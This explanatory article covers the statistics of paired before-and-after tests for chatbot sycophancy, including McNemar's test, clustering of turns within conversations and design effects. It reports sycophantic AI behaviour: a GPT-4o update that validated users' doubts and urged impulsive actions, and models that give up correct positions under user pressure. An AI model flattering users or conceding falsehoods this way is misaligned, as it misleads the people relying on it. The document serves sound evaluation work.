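# Statistical power and clustering in paired before-and-after conversation comparisons

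## How a before-and-after conversation test works

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true. A sycophantic model praises weak work, endorses a false claim, or gives up a correct answer because the user insists. Developers try to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation) or by training a new version of the model. A before-and-after conversation test checks whether the change worked by running the same written situations against the old and new versions and comparing how often each one fails.

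An update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, showed why developers need such tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on April 25, 2025 and began to reverse it on April 28 because the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before launch, offline evaluations, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines as tests on a fixed set of messages, "generally looked good". People also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, where a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

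More data would probably not have helped either check. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and the A/B tests measured approval, which flattery can raise. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem. A test therefore has to score the right behaviour before statistics can help. The statistical problem is then to tell a real fall in the failure rate from one due to chance.

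### Scenarios, versions, reruns and turns

The top level of the data is the scenario, a written situation in which a user applies pressure. *FIGS*, a benchmark for sycophancy (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a team lead who wants help with a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of intent. The developer runs every scenario on both versions of the model, and each run on one version is a conversation. Because a chat model's word choice is partly random, the developer may repeat a run, and each repeat is a rerun. Each assistant reply in a conversation is a turn, which a judge, usually another language model, scores as a pass or a failure. Replies at the same position in the before and after conversations form a turn pair.

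A test that runs 100 scenarios three times on each of two versions, with five turns per run, yields 3,000 scored replies from only 100 scenarios. Much of the disagreement over how to analyse these tests is about whether the sample size is 3,000 or 100.

Reruns matter because results vary from one run to the next. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran three models on the same scenarios, the sycophancy failure rates moved by 3 to 5 percentage points with nothing changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that one model evaluated twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two different models. A four-point drop in the failure rate after a prompt change may therefore be only run-to-run variation.

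### Pairing

Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Pulipaka and colleagues found that failures were most frequent in conversations about family and friends and least frequent in those about science and technology. If the "before" test happened to include more conversations about family and friends than the "after" test, the failure rate would fall even if the model had not changed. Pairing removes this problem by using the same scenarios in both tests, so each scenario's difficulty affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

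Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the algebra for two models that answer the same questions. With n scenarios and one score per version, the variance of the estimated difference is

(variance of the before scores + variance of the after scores − 2 × their covariance) / n.

An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance between the before and after scores. This covariance is positive whenever the two versions tend to do worse on the same scenarios, as two versions of one model usually do. If the before and after scores are equally variable, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a fraction equal to their correlation.

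Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions on the same 100 scenarios, with one verdict per conversation. Both versions fail in 25 scenarios, only the old version in 15, only the new version in 5, and neither in 55. The failure rate therefore falls by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%. The standard error of this fall is the typical amount by which it would vary if the developer repeated the whole test many times with freshly drawn scenarios. An analyst who treats the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples gets a standard error of 6.7 points, while one who uses the 100 paired differences gets 4.4 points. Both calculations use the same conversations and give the same estimate of the fall.

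### From standard errors to a verdict

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Over many repetitions of the test, intervals built this way would contain the true difference about 95% of the time. In the example, the paired interval runs from about a 1-point fall in failures to a 19-point fall. The unpaired interval runs from a 3-point rise to a 23-point fall, so we can't tell from it whether the change helped.

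The same information can be presented as a test of the null hypothesis that the two versions have the same true failure rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Here it is about 0.02 with pairing and 0.14 without. People often misread it as the probability that the change did nothing. By convention, analysts declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. The false-positive rate, which is the share of tests that declare a difference when there is none, should then be 5% if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. One way to check the false-positive rate is to compare a model with itself, since any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

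Tests can also miss real improvements. A test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. If the true fall were 10 points and the two versions gave different results as often as in the example, a test with 100 paired scenarios would detect the fall a little over 60% of the time. An unpaired analysis of the same conversations would detect it only about 25% of the time.

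All these figures assume that observations are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. This is roughly true of separately written scenarios, but not of turns in the same conversation. If a model concedes the user's point in its second reply, the input for its third includes that concession, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

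The intraclass correlation measures how strongly observations from the same group resemble one another. In a paired test, the difference for a turn pair is +1 if the old version failed and the new one passed, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if the outcomes match. The relevant intraclass correlation is the within-scenario correlation, which is the correlation between these differences at different turns of the same scenario. At a correlation of zero, each turn pair adds new information, while at one, every turn pair in a scenario repeats the first, so 100 scenarios with five turns each provide only as much information as 100 observations, not 500. Pairing does not remove this correlation, because subtraction cancels a scenario's general difficulty but a new prompt may still help a great deal across the turns of some scenarios and not at all in others.

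### Three ways to produce the conversations

How much the turns depend on one another, and whether the question arises at all, depends on where the user's messages come from.

The simplest design is a fixed user script. For *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 five-turn scenarios and had GPT-4o score every reply. In the debate scenarios, the user sends the same message of disagreement four times, with no new argument, so a model that gives up its position is responding to pressure alone. In the stereotype scenarios, the user first cites personal experience, then claims that many others agree, then cites outside evidence, and finally suggests that the trait is innate. Both versions of a model receive identical user messages, which makes turn pairs easy to compare, although from the second turn on each version also reads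 its own earlier replies. The weakness is that a scripted user cannot react and may repeat a challenge that the model has just answered.

An adaptive simulated user is a second language model that plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes. Pulipaka and colleagues give it a plan, a personal profile and a texting style, and let it send five messages. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) let a stubborn, mistaken user argue for up to 25 turns. Models capitulated substantially more to this user than to scripts generated in advance. Collapse was also more common in longer conversations. Depending on the model and the type of scenario, 0% to 57% of conversations had collapsed after five turns, and 20% to 97% after 25.

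This realism complicates the statistics, because the before and after conversations diverge after the first reply. By the fourth turn, the old version may be answering an emotional appeal while the new one answers a demand for evidence. The scenario is still a fair unit of comparison, but a turn pair now matches replies to different messages. In Tang and colleagues' protocol, some turn pairs don't exist, because a run stops as soon as the model collapses. If the old version gives in at turn 6 and the new one holds out to turn 25, only the first six turns have replies from both.

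A long conversation does not always produce many scores. Tang and colleagues score every reply, but the judge in *FIGS* reads the whole transcript and gives it a single sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), by contrast, reports the share of all assistant messages that comply with policy in simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

The remaining design starts from a stored conversation and regenerates only the last reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a recent conversation with real users, deleting the old model's reply, having the candidate model write a new one, and grading it. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, explains that the conversation may include several earlier user and assistant turns, but these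 are context and receive no score. A conversation with six earlier replies therefore contributes one verdict for the old version and one for the new, just as a conversation with none would. In a related study, OpenAI had five models each rewrite the last reply of roughly 100,000 public conversations, which gives each model about 100,000 scored replies. Because each version has only one scored reply per conversation, there is no turn clustering to correct. Verdicts can still be clustered in other ways, for instance when one person contributed several of the conversations or when the developer reruns each of them.

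This design gives the new version no chance to behave better earlier in the conversation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured the effect on a different skill, keeping track of a user's changing requirements. They selected scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, gave one model the other's full earlier conversation, and scored only its final reply. A model that had failed now passed in 62.5% of cases, and one that had passed now failed in 60.4%. Reusing a model's own stored conversation changed no verdicts. Overall scores also varied with the design. On 200 matched cases, models passed 32.5% when only the last reply was their own, 36.5% with a reactive user and 43.5% with a script.

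OpenAI, by contrast, found no meaningful gain in preliminary experiments from simulating more than one reply. One reply may well be enough for its purpose, which was to estimate how often unwanted behaviour occurs in ordinary traffic. Sycophancy under pressure looks closer to the case Chen and colleagues studied, because it builds up over a conversation. In *FIGS*, 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. If the old version wrote the stored conversations, the new one has to continue from any concessions the old one made, and the test measures recovery from sycophancy more than resistance to it.

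Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used this design as a deliberately hard test, having newer models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. A developer who borrows the method should also regenerate the last reply with the old version. Some of the original failures happened by chance, and a baseline made up entirely of failures would make any new version look like an improvement.

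The designs can give conflicting results for the same model. In an earlier round of tests, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 far less sycophantic than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when a simulated user pressured the models. But when it had to continue stored conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Four ways to analyse the results

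When a test scores several turns per conversation, the analyst can handle them in four ways. The first is to reduce each conversation to a single verdict and compare the verdicts scenario by scenario. The second is to count every turn as a separate observation, which gives the largest apparent sample. The third is to keep all the turns but compute cluster-robust standard errors, which treat scenarios as independent of each other and allow any correlation within them. The fourth is to fit a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each scenario has its own randomly varying baseline and, if the analyst specifies it, its own response to the change. Choosing among these methods requires considering how strongly turns within a scenario are correlated, how each method behaves when there are few scenarios, and which scenarios and users the result covers.

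## Scoring each conversation once and using McNemar's test

The simplest of the four methods gives each conversation a single verdict, so a test with 200 scenarios has a sample size of 200.

The main argument for this method is that the developer sampled scenarios. The 200 scenarios represent the many situations in which a user might put pressure on the model, and another developer would have written a different 200. The turns within each conversation are not separate samples of those situations.

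Laboratory scientists face the same choice when they take many measurements from a few subjects. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* gives an example with 12 subjects, several lymph node samples per subject and several slices per sample. Measurements from the same subject were usually close together and often far from those of other subjects. If the analyst reduces each subject to one summary value, an ordinary t-test on the 12 values is reasonable because the subjects are independent. The article calls this solution crude, and *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* notes that summary values allow standard tests but lose information.

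Using one verdict per scenario also remains valid however strongly the turns within a conversation are correlated, so the analyst does not have to estimate that correlation. It works even when a simulated user says different things to the two versions, or when one run stops early, because each conversation still gets a verdict. It also often matches the harm that the developer wants to prevent. If a model endorses a false claim in its third reply, it may already have misled the user, whatever it writes later.

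### From a table of pairs to a test

Suppose a developer runs 200 scenarios against the old and new versions of a model. The old version fails in 80 of them and the new version in 62, so the failure rate falls from 40% to 31%. Sorting the scenarios by both verdicts gives this table:

| | New version fails | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Old version passes | 12 | 108 | 120 |
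| Total | 62 | 138 | 200 |

Forty-two pairs are discordant: 30 scenarios went from failure to pass ("fixed") and 12 went from pass to failure ("newly broken"). The other 158 pairs are concordant, meaning both versions got the same verdict.

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, showed how to test the difference between two rates that come from matched observations. Here, b is the number of scenarios the new version fixed and c is the number it newly broke. Both versions failed 50 scenarios, so the old version failed 50 + b in total and the new version failed 50 + c. The difference is b − c, which is 18. The 108 scenarios that both versions passed appear in neither total. The two versions therefore have the same true failure rate exactly when a scenario is as likely to be fixed as to be newly broken.

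If that null hypothesis is true, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. In 42 tosses we would expect 21 fixed scenarios, with a standard deviation of √42 / 2, or 3.24. The observed 30 is 9 more than expected, which is 2.78 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this number, and it simplifies to

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.71.

With enough discordant pairs, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Under the null hypothesis, a value of 7.71 or more has a probability of about 0.0055. An unpaired test comparing 80 failures out of 200 with 62 out of 200 gives a p-value of about 0.06, just over the usual 0.05 threshold.

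The failure rates alone do not determine the test result. If the new version had fixed 18 scenarios and broken none, the rates would still be 40% and 31%, but the statistic would be 18 and the p-value about 0.00002. If it had fixed 60 and broken 42, the statistic would be 3.18 and the p-value about 0.07. Readers therefore cannot check the result if a developer publishes only the two rates.

Concordant pairs drop out of McNemar's test, but they still affect the size of the improvement. If the developer added 800 easy scenarios that both versions passed, b and c would stay at 30 and 12 and the p-value would not change, but the fall in the failure rate would shrink from 9 percentage points to 1.8.

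### A confidence interval for the fall

A confidence interval needs the variance of the difference within each scenario. This difference is +1 for a fixed scenario, −1 for a newly broken one and 0 for a concordant pair. Its square is 1 for every discordant pair, so the average square is the discordant share, here 21%. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance for one scenario, and dividing by the number of scenarios, n, gives the variance of the estimated fall:

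[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n = (0.21 − 0.09²) / 200.

The standard error is the square root of this figure, or 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to one of 15.2. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, but the size of the improvement remains quite uncertain. A 3-point fall might not justify a new system prompt that makes the model less pleasant to use, while a 15-point fall probably would.

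McNemar's test uses a slightly different standard error because the null hypothesis sets the average difference to zero, which removes the squared term from the formula. The gap is tiny in this example, but the test and the interval can disagree when there are few scenarios. With 20 scenarios, six fixed and one newly broken, McNemar's chi-square p-value is 0.06, but the interval excludes zero, running from a 1.5-point fall to a 48.5-point fall. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes an interval by Tango that avoids such conflicts because it comes from the same formula as the corresponding test.

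Readers can also use the link between the test and the table to reconstruct a table that a paper doesn't report. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows that the two rates, the number of pairs and the p-value are enough. In one hospital study of 60 matched pairs of patients, 70% of one group died and 50% of the other, with a p-value of 0.023. That p-value means the 20-point difference was 2.27 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was 20 / 2.27, or 8.8 points, which implies 28 discordant pairs. Since the groups differed by 12 deaths, the pairs must have split 20 to 8, which gives a confidence interval from 3.5 to 37 points. The same steps would work for a published sycophancy comparison if its p-value came from McNemar's chi-square test.

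### Exact, mid-p and one-sided versions

The chi-square distribution is an approximation that can be poor when there are few discordant pairs. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. If fixed and newly broken scenarios were equally likely, the probability of 12 or fewer newly broken scenarios among 42 discordant pairs would be 0.0040. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0079.

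Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version of the test, which textbooks often recommend for small samples. They calculated the false-positive rates of five versions in 9,595 settings, with between 10 and 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.05. The exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never went above 3.7%. A rate so far below 5% makes real differences harder to detect. The exact test needed 49 pairs on average to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, compared with 42 for the chi-square version.

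The exact test is so conservative because pairs come in whole numbers, which limits the possible p-values. With eight discordant pairs, a split of seven to one gives a p-value of 0.070 and a split of eight to none gives 0.008, with nothing in between. Only the eight-to-none split is significant at the 5% level, so the false-positive rate in this case is 0.8% rather than 5%.

Fagerland and his co-authors recommend the mid-p version as a compromise. Its p-value is the two-sided exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. In the invented table, this gives 0.0079 − 0.0025 = 0.0054. The false-positive rate of the mid-p test stayed below 5% in all 9,595 settings, and the test was almost as powerful as the chi-square test. The chi-square test's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, but never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and his co-authors see no use for the "continuity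 correction" found in many textbooks, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. This correction makes the chi-square test about as conservative as the exact test.

A developer can also use a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The exact one-sided p-value for whether the new version fails less often is 0.0040, half the two-sided value. The developer has to choose the direction before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards doubles the false-positive rate. A one-sided test for improvement also cannot detect harm. If the new version had fixed 12 scenarios and broken 30, the p-value would be above 0.99, and the analyst would conclude only that there was no evidence of improvement. A two-sided test seems safer for most changes meant to reduce sycophancy, because a new prompt can backfire.

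### Small losses and harmless flips

One-sided tests make more sense when only harm matters. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) test whether a model has become less accurate after engineers make it cheaper to run. They take the questions on which the original and cheaper models got different verdicts, and count how many went from right to wrong. If the cheaper model is just as accurate, the true proportion of these questions that went from right to wrong should be one half. They use an exact one-sided McNemar test to check whether it is higher.

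The team first measured how often verdicts change for no important reason. They gave 25,282 benchmark questions to Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then repeated the evaluation under four conditions that should in theory make no difference. They reran the same command, switched the serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts flipped because of tiny rounding errors, which can change a model's answer even when it isn't set to choose words at random.

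These flips went in both directions about equally. In the plain rerun, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, and the test correctly detected no loss of accuracy in any of the four conditions. Of the 331 flips in that rerun, 328 came from mathematics problems, where the model writes out a solution, and none came from the multiple-choice questions. Conversations are probably even more prone to flips, because they contain several long replies and developers usually run chat models with random word choice turned on.

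Kübler and colleagues then tested changes that could make the model less accurate. One stored part of the model's record of the text so far at lower numerical precision. With this change, 1,241 answers went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.000017. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, whereas treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples would give about 0.44.

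Another compressed version of the same model had nearly as many flips, 8.7% of verdicts compared with 9.0%. But 1,095 of its answers got worse and 1,106 got better, so there was no sign of a loss. The number of changed verdicts is therefore a poor guide to whether a model got better or worse. In the invented sycophancy table, some of the 42 discordant pairs would probably have appeared even if the developer had compared the old version with itself.

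Random flips of this kind do not bias McNemar's test, but they reduce its power. If run-to-run variation added ten fixed and ten newly broken scenarios to the invented table, the difference between b and c would still be 18, but the statistic would fall from 7.71 to 324 / 62 = 5.23 and the p-value would rise to 0.02.

Reruns can reduce this noise, as long as the analyst doesn't count each one as a new pair. Kübler and co-authors describe the extreme case where every rerun produces the same verdicts. Counting three identical reruns of the invented table separately would give 90 fixed and 36 newly broken pairs. The statistic would triple to 23.1 and the p-value drop to about 0.000002, even though the reruns added no information. Kübler and co-authors recommend averaging the reruns of each scenario first, so that each scenario still counts once.

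### Reducing a conversation to one score

When the judge scores each turn separately, the analyst needs a rule for combining the scores into one, and the choice of rule can change the result. The following table shows three invented scenarios with five turns each, where P is a pass and F is a failure.

| Scenario | Old version | New version | Any failure | Share of failing turns | First failing turn |
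|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P F F F F | P P P P F | fail → fail | 80% → 20% | 2 → 5 |
| B | P P F P P | P P P F F | fail → fail | 20% → 40% | 3 → 4 |
| C | P P P P F | P P P P P | fail → pass | 20% → 0% | 5 → none |

The strictest rule fails a conversation if any of its turns fails. It suits cases where one sycophantic reply is enough to cause harm, and it produces the paired pass/fail results that McNemar's test uses. But it ignores how many turns failed and when. Scenario A counts as no change, even though the new version's first failure came three turns later, while the smaller improvement in scenario C counts as a change from fail to pass.

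This rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed 3% of good replies, independently each time, about 14% of flawless five-turn conversations would fail. When conversations are very long, nearly all of them may contain a failure somewhere, as with some models in Tang and colleagues' 25-turn tests. A modest improvement could then turn a failure into a pass in only a few scenarios.

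If the judge grades severity, the analyst can score each conversation by its worst turn. If the judge gives only pass or fail, this is the same as the any-failure rule. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka and colleagues have the judge score each conversation from 1 to 4 by its worst turn, ignoring any later hedging, and count a score of 2 or more as a failure. The full scale shows whether severe failures have become mild ones, but the cut-off hides this because a conversation that improves from 4 to 2 still counts as a failure.

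The share of failing turns uses every score and reflects partial improvements such as the one in scenario A. If all conversations have the same length, its average over scenarios is the failure rate per turn. It ignores the order of the turns, so a model that fails once early on and recovers gets the same score as one that fails only on the last turn. It is a bad choice for tests that stop at the first failure, because the share then depends on when the conversation ended: a failure at turn 2 would score 50%, and one at turn 10 would score 10%.

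Other researchers record how long the model kept its stance. Hong and colleagues' measure, Turn of Flip, is the first turn at which the model departs from the stance it should keep. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) counts the turns before that departure, so a model that first departs on turn 3 scores 2 under this measure and 3 under Hong's. Either definition works if the analyst uses it for both versions. Medical and psychological researchers have long used similar measures. A guide from a British brain research unit, MRC CBU's *Using summary measures for repeated observations*, includes the time taken to reach a particular value in its list of summary measures.

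The time to first failure ignores everything after that failure, including any recovery, and a single misjudged reply can change it completely. It also has no obvious value for a conversation that never fails. Recording 6 for a model that does not fail in any of the five turns assumes that it would have failed on the sixth.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, solve this problem with survival analysis, which studies how long an event takes to happen. They challenged nine models with up to eight follow-up messages and treated conversations without an error as "censored", meaning that the time to failure is known only to be longer than the test. This separates whether a model fails from when it fails. They kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. In a before-and-after test, the same filter would drop every scenario that either version got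 wrong at the start, so the test could not compare first answers.

Hong and colleagues measure inconsistency with Number of Flip, the number of times a model changes its position, alongside Turn of Flip. Number of Flip is less useful as a single score because a model that agrees with the user in its first reply and never reconsiders has zero flips, the same as a model that never gives in.

No rule is best for every test, but the developer should choose one before looking at the results. An analyst who tries several and reports the one with the smallest p-value will have a false positive rate above 5%.

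### Scores with more than two values

McNemar's test works only for scores with two possible values. For shares of failing turns, severity grades or averages over reruns, the analyst subtracts the new score from the old one in each scenario and tests the differences.

The usual choice is the paired t-test. It divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. It then compares the result with a t distribution, which makes a small allowance for estimating the standard deviation from the data. The same calculation works for pass/fail verdicts. In the invented table, it gives a t of 2.83 and a p-value of about 0.005, almost the same p-value as McNemar's test.

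The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is less sensitive to a few extreme scenarios. It drops scenarios with no difference, ranks the rest by the size of the difference, and compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the deteriorations. With pass/fail verdicts, all non-zero differences are the same size and so share one rank, which makes the test equivalent to McNemar's.

The t-test and the signed-rank test can disagree when a change helps a little in many scenarios but makes a few much worse. The signed-rank test may then find an improvement even though the average share of failing turns has not changed. The t-test is better for checking whether the failure rate fell, because it tests the average. The signed-rank test is more useful when a few extreme scenarios would otherwise dominate the result.

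Severity grades also have uneven steps: a drop from 4 to 3 may not be worth the same as a drop from 2 to 1, but the t-test and the signed-rank test treat them as equal. A sign test avoids this problem by counting only how many scenarios got better and how many got worse, and putting those two counts into McNemar's formula. It also suits the time to first failure. A model that never fails has lasted longer than one that fails on turn 4, so the analyst can compare them without inventing a failure time for the first model.

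Kübler and colleagues prefer a permutation test for scores with more than two values. If the change made no difference, the labels "old" and "new" would be interchangeable within each scenario. The test therefore swaps them at random in about half the scenarios, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the proportion of shuffled differences that are at least as large as the observed one. Unlike the t-test, the permutation test doesn't rely on a large sample. On a set of pass/fail scores, it gave a p-value of 0.219, compared with 0.220 for the exact McNemar test.

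They also measured how much evidence an analyst loses by simplifying detailed scores. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, they scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a correct one. For a heavily compressed model, the permutation test on the full scores gave a p-value of 0.00001. Counting only which model did better on each question gave 0.023, and converting the scores to pass or fail gave 0.042. For a mildly compressed model, the p-values were 0.0014, 0.0018 and 0.047, in the same order. Pass/fail scoring lost a great deal of evidence for both models, but counting wins and losses lost very little for the mildly compressed one.

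A developer whose judge scores every turn can avoid much of this loss without treating turns as independent. With 200 scenarios of five turns each, a paired t-test on the share of failing turns in each conversation uses all 1,000 turn pairs but still has a sample size of 200.

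## Counting every turn as a separate observation

If a judge scores every reply, a developer can also enter each turn pair into an unmodified McNemar's test. Forty scenarios of five turns then give 200 pairs, the same number as 200 scenarios with one verdict each.

Scoring each turn is useful because it shows where in a conversation a model gives way, which a single verdict hides. When Tang and colleagues had a mistaken user defend false factual claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had each collapsed in about half of their conversations after five turns and in more than 90% after 25. But after ten turns, Gemini had collapsed in 93% of its conversations and DeepSeek in only 76%.

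Turn scores also let researchers link failures to what the user has just written. Across 15,771 turns in the same study, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns where the user appealed to emotion and 20.0% of those where the user relied on faulty logic. A developer could use such figures to decide which kind of pressure a new system prompt should address.

These descriptions are useful whether or not the turns are independent. Counting every turn becomes a problem when the number of turns is used to calculate a standard error or a p-value. A t-test on each conversation's share of failing turns also uses all the scores, so using them all is not a reason to count turns separately. A better argument for doing so is that pairing has already removed whatever the turns of a scenario have in common.

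Some evidence supports this defence. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, about 20 per prompt. Answers to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so for comparisons between different sets of prompts, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. But every model answered the same prompts, which makes comparisons between models more precise. The usual correction for clustering would widen the margin of error on those comparisons, when it should be narrower.

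A simulation in R-bloggers' *Analyzing a binary outcome arising out of within-cluster, pair-matched randomization* (2019) gives a similar result. It models a diabetes trial at 20 clinics, some with better outcomes than others, where researchers match similar patients within each clinic and treat one of each pair. In 1,000 simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, McNemar's test, which doesn't account for clinics, gave false positives only 3.5% of the time. A version that adjusts for clustering gave them 4.8% of the time. When the treatment worked, the ordinary test detected the effect in 76.6% of trials and the adjusted test in 73.1%, so the unnecessary correction slightly reduced power.

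### What pairing removes and what it leaves

A simple linear model shows when this defence works. Let a be the difficulty of a scenario, δ the average improvement across all scenarios, and u the amount by which the improvement in this scenario differs from that average. The failure scores at one turn are then

old version: a + noise

new version: a − (δ + u) + noise.

Subtracting the new score from the old one gives the difference for that turn pair:

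d = δ + u + e,

where e is the noise left over from both replies. The difficulty a has cancelled, as the defence requires. But u remains, and it has the same value at every turn of the scenario. Two turn pairs from one scenario therefore tend to lie on the same side of the average. If τ² is the variance of u across scenarios and σ² is the variance of e, the within-scenario correlation is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

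The clinic simulation produced no excess false positives because its author assumed the treatment works equally well everywhere, which makes u zero. The author says this assumption may or may not be reasonable.

The assumption that a change has the same effect in every scenario is hard to defend for sycophancy. An instruction to ask for evidence may help when a user accuses a colleague of bad faith, but do nothing when a user wants praise for a poem. Scenarios also differ in how much they can improve, since one that the old version always passes cannot improve at all, while one that it always fails can improve by 100 percentage points. A change that works at all will therefore almost always work better in some scenarios than in others.

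Chance can also make turn pairs correlated. A model that happens to concede early may go on conceding, as Claude Opus 4.5 usually did in Anthropic's test with stored conversations. An unlucky early reply lowers one version's later scores but not the other's, so subtraction doesn't remove its effect. This happens even when a developer compares a model with itself and u is zero in every scenario. In the clinic simulation, by contrast, one patient's outcome doesn't affect the next patient's.

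An adaptive user weakens the pairing further. The model above assumes that both versions face the same difficulty at each turn, but in Tang and colleagues' protocol this is true only of the opening question. After that, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics in response to the latest reply, so later turn pairs no longer share a prompt. Some tactics, such as emotional appeals, weakened a model's position much more often than others, so the two prompts may not be equally hard to resist. Some of that difference in difficulty is an effect of the change itself, because the new version's replies led the user to a different tactic. Since each message builds on the previous ones, an early divergence can also affect every later turn pair in the scenario. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, the simulated user's plan has an entry for each message, which probably keeps the two conversations more similar.

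The relevant correlation is the one between differences within a scenario. The correlation between raw scores can be much higher, because it includes the scenario's difficulty, which pairing removes. It can also be much lower. For example, if the old version fails 80% of turns in every scenario, each independently, its raw scores have no within-scenario correlation. If a new prompt then eliminates failures in half of the scenarios and leaves the failure rate at 80% in the rest, with failures still independent, the differences have a within-scenario correlation of 0.4.

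In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) had seven models edit code in response to two styles of feedback on 36 tasks, repeating each task 13 times. Each model therefore produced 468 pairs of results from only 36 tasks. Lamberti calculated the intraclass correlation from the paired differences, which is also the right choice for turn pairs.

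### The design effect

The next step is to work out how much a given correlation matters. Suppose each scenario has m turn pairs, each difference has variance s², and any two differences in the same scenario have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs²:

variance of the sum = ms² + m(m − 1)ρs².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the scenario's average difference:

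(s² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the turn pairs were independent, the variance would be s² / m. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Averaging over many scenarios divides both variances by the number of scenarios, so their ratio stays the same.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish developed this measure for samples of people drawn in groups, and medical researchers now use it to plan trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider.

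Dividing the number of turn pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would provide the same precision. At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, five turn pairs from one scenario give the same precision as 1.9 independent pairs. Longer conversations add little, because the effective sample size per scenario cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5 here.

The formula treats all turns in a scenario as equally correlated, but neighbouring turns may resemble each other more than distant ones. If so, ρ should be the average correlation over all pairings of turns. For example, if the correlation is 0.4 for neighbouring turns, 0.16 for turns two steps apart, and keeps shrinking by the same factor with each further step, the average over five turns is 0.22. The design effect is then 1.9, compared with 2.6 if every pairing had a correlation of 0.4.

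Conversations of different lengths need another adjustment, because a long conversation contributes more turn pairs and they all share the same scenario. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the formula

design effect = 1 + [(1 + CV²)m̄ − 1]ρ,

where m̄ is the average number of turn pairs and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average.

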